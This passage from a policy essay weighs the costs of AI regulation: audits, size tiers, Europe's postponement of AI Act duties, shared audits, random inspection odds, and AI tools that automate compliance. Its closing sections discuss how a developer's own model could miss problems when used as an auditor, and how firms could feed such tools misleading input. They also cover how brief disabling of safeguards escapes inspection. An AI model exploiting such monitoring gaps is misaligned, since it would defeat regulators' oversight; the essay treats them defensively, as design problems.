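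Rules can also preserve bad methods. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law describes the risk of entrenching ineffective policies by acting too early and of leaving people exposed to serious harm by acting too late. King praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical standards to licensed experts, who can update them. The experts may still be slow to drop a test, especially if they charge for running it, and developers could end up paying for it long after models had learned to recognise it. To prevent this, required tests could expire after two years unless the regulator showed that they were still finding problems.

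Monitoring can also bring in money. The Carnegie Endowment expects many governments to want confidence that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow its use. If a trusted report led hospitals or foreign governments to buy enough to add 1% to our company's $1.67 billion of revenue, the extra revenue would be $17 million, more than the assumed audit fee.

The savings could be much larger if monitoring prevented a ban. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip shutdown, keeping the 70,000 chips that served customers running would save about $3.4 million a day in lost rent, enough in three days to pay for a year of audits. But this counts as a benefit only if the ban was a real possibility, and developers may reasonably suspect politicians of threatening bans to make audits look attractive.

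### Europe's postponement

Concern about burdens has already delayed one set of AI rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to several digital laws, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

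The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Complying with a rule before its details are settled is expensive, because a company may have to redo the work. But the postponement penalised companies that had prepared on time, and it left job applicants and borrowers without the promised protections for longer. Companies may also conclude that they are better off missing a deadline together than meeting it.

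The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI. The AI Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so Europe eased the burden on many ordinary businesses while still monitoring those developers. That seems sensible, since a few very large developers can afford legal advice about unclear rules much more easily than a small company that sells recruitment software.

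### Ways to make monitoring cheaper

Tiers based on size spare small companies most of the burden, but they can miss a dangerous developer. King notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion without any revenue and still escape the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which requires both high spending and high revenue. King would apply the tier's rules to a company that met either test. This would add very little to the system's total cost, because few companies spend so much, and one that does can afford an assessment. Congress could also give companies a year after they reach a tier to arrange their first assessment, which would make the change less abrupt than the one French companies face at 50 employees.

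A company regulated by several governments may have to prove the same thing to each one. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), calls this "the 50-state tollbooth problem", after the tolls that medieval merchants paid along the Rhine. King warns that contradictory state rules could force companies to make different products for different states.

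Suppose three authorities each require their own $10 million audit. Together, the audits would cost $30 million, or 9% of yearly spending for a developer that has only just reached the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. If all three accepted the same $10 million audit, with a $1 million supplement for each authority's special questions, the total would fall to $13 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, which could allow this kind of saving once such standards exist.

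A shared audit relies more on one auditor. If three separate audits each had an independent 50% chance of finding a violation, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single audit. In practice, three auditors would read many of the same documents and make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. The authorities could spend part of the saving on repeating a random sample of the auditor's work, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

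Random checks can replace some continuous monitoring. If an inspector visits on n randomly chosen days in a year, and a violation is visible for d days, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − d / 365)^n.

Inspectors who make 12 unannounced one-day visits a year have about a 97% chance of discovering a violation that is visible for 90 days, but only a 9% chance if it is visible for three days. These visits cost much less than a permanent team and work well for long violations, such as a large undeclared training run. They are unlikely to catch a brief one, such as somebody disabling a safeguard for an afternoon, unless tamper-proof logs let an inspector find it months later. A regulator that wants fewer visits should therefore require such logs first.

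### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier say they generally take opposite sides on whether there should be more or less regulation, but both suggest that AI itself will make AI regulation cheaper. AI systems could run safety tests, search for weaknesses in other models, watch for incidents, draft reports and answer regulators' questions. Paul Ohm, a law professor whose essay they discuss, expects this to bring the cost of compliance close to zero.

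O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain. An AI agent that works only on a computer cannot guard a data centre, and some tests need people because they examine what people would do with the model. Automation also cannot shorten a waiting period that the law sets at a fixed number of months. Since delay may be the largest cost for a leading developer, cheaper paperwork would help less than it first seems.

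O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. This would protect small companies from an expensive duty, and software developers would know to expect a market for such a tool.

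It would also be hard to tell when the trigger's conditions had been met. Testers would have to try the tool on about 300 dangerous models, and see it catch every one, to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such models, by the same rule of thumb as for sampling records. There may not be 300 sufficiently different models that can help to make a pathogen, and hopefully nobody will create them for testing. Even a tool that met the standard would raise many false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 models were dangerous, it would flag about 5 correctly and 10 by mistake.

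The more serious problem, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the danger may arrive before the tool that automates compliance. A trigger would then keep the rule from taking effect when people most needed it. It would make more sense to apply the rule immediately to the largest developers, who can afford to comply by hand, and use the trigger to decide when to extend it to smaller ones.

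Whether to trust AI with this work depends on the task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check. So an AI system could reasonably run an established test a thousand times or compare a report with the records behind it, but it should not yet decide which risks to test for or whether a safety plan is adequate.

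A developer's own model is an especially poor choice to check the developer. It may miss the same problems as the model it is examining, and the company controls its instructions and inputs. A regulator could require a model from another supplier and plant known violations in the records to see how many the model finds. If the model found 45 of 50, the regulator would know that it was missing about one in ten violations of the kinds planted. People would also need to read a random sample of the records the model cleared.

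O'Keefe and Frazier would let regulators reward companies that properly use an approved tool, for instance with fewer inspections. A company that fed the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose this benefit. But the regulator could not rely on the same tool to detect the deception, so some of the remaining inspections should check what the company had given the tool.
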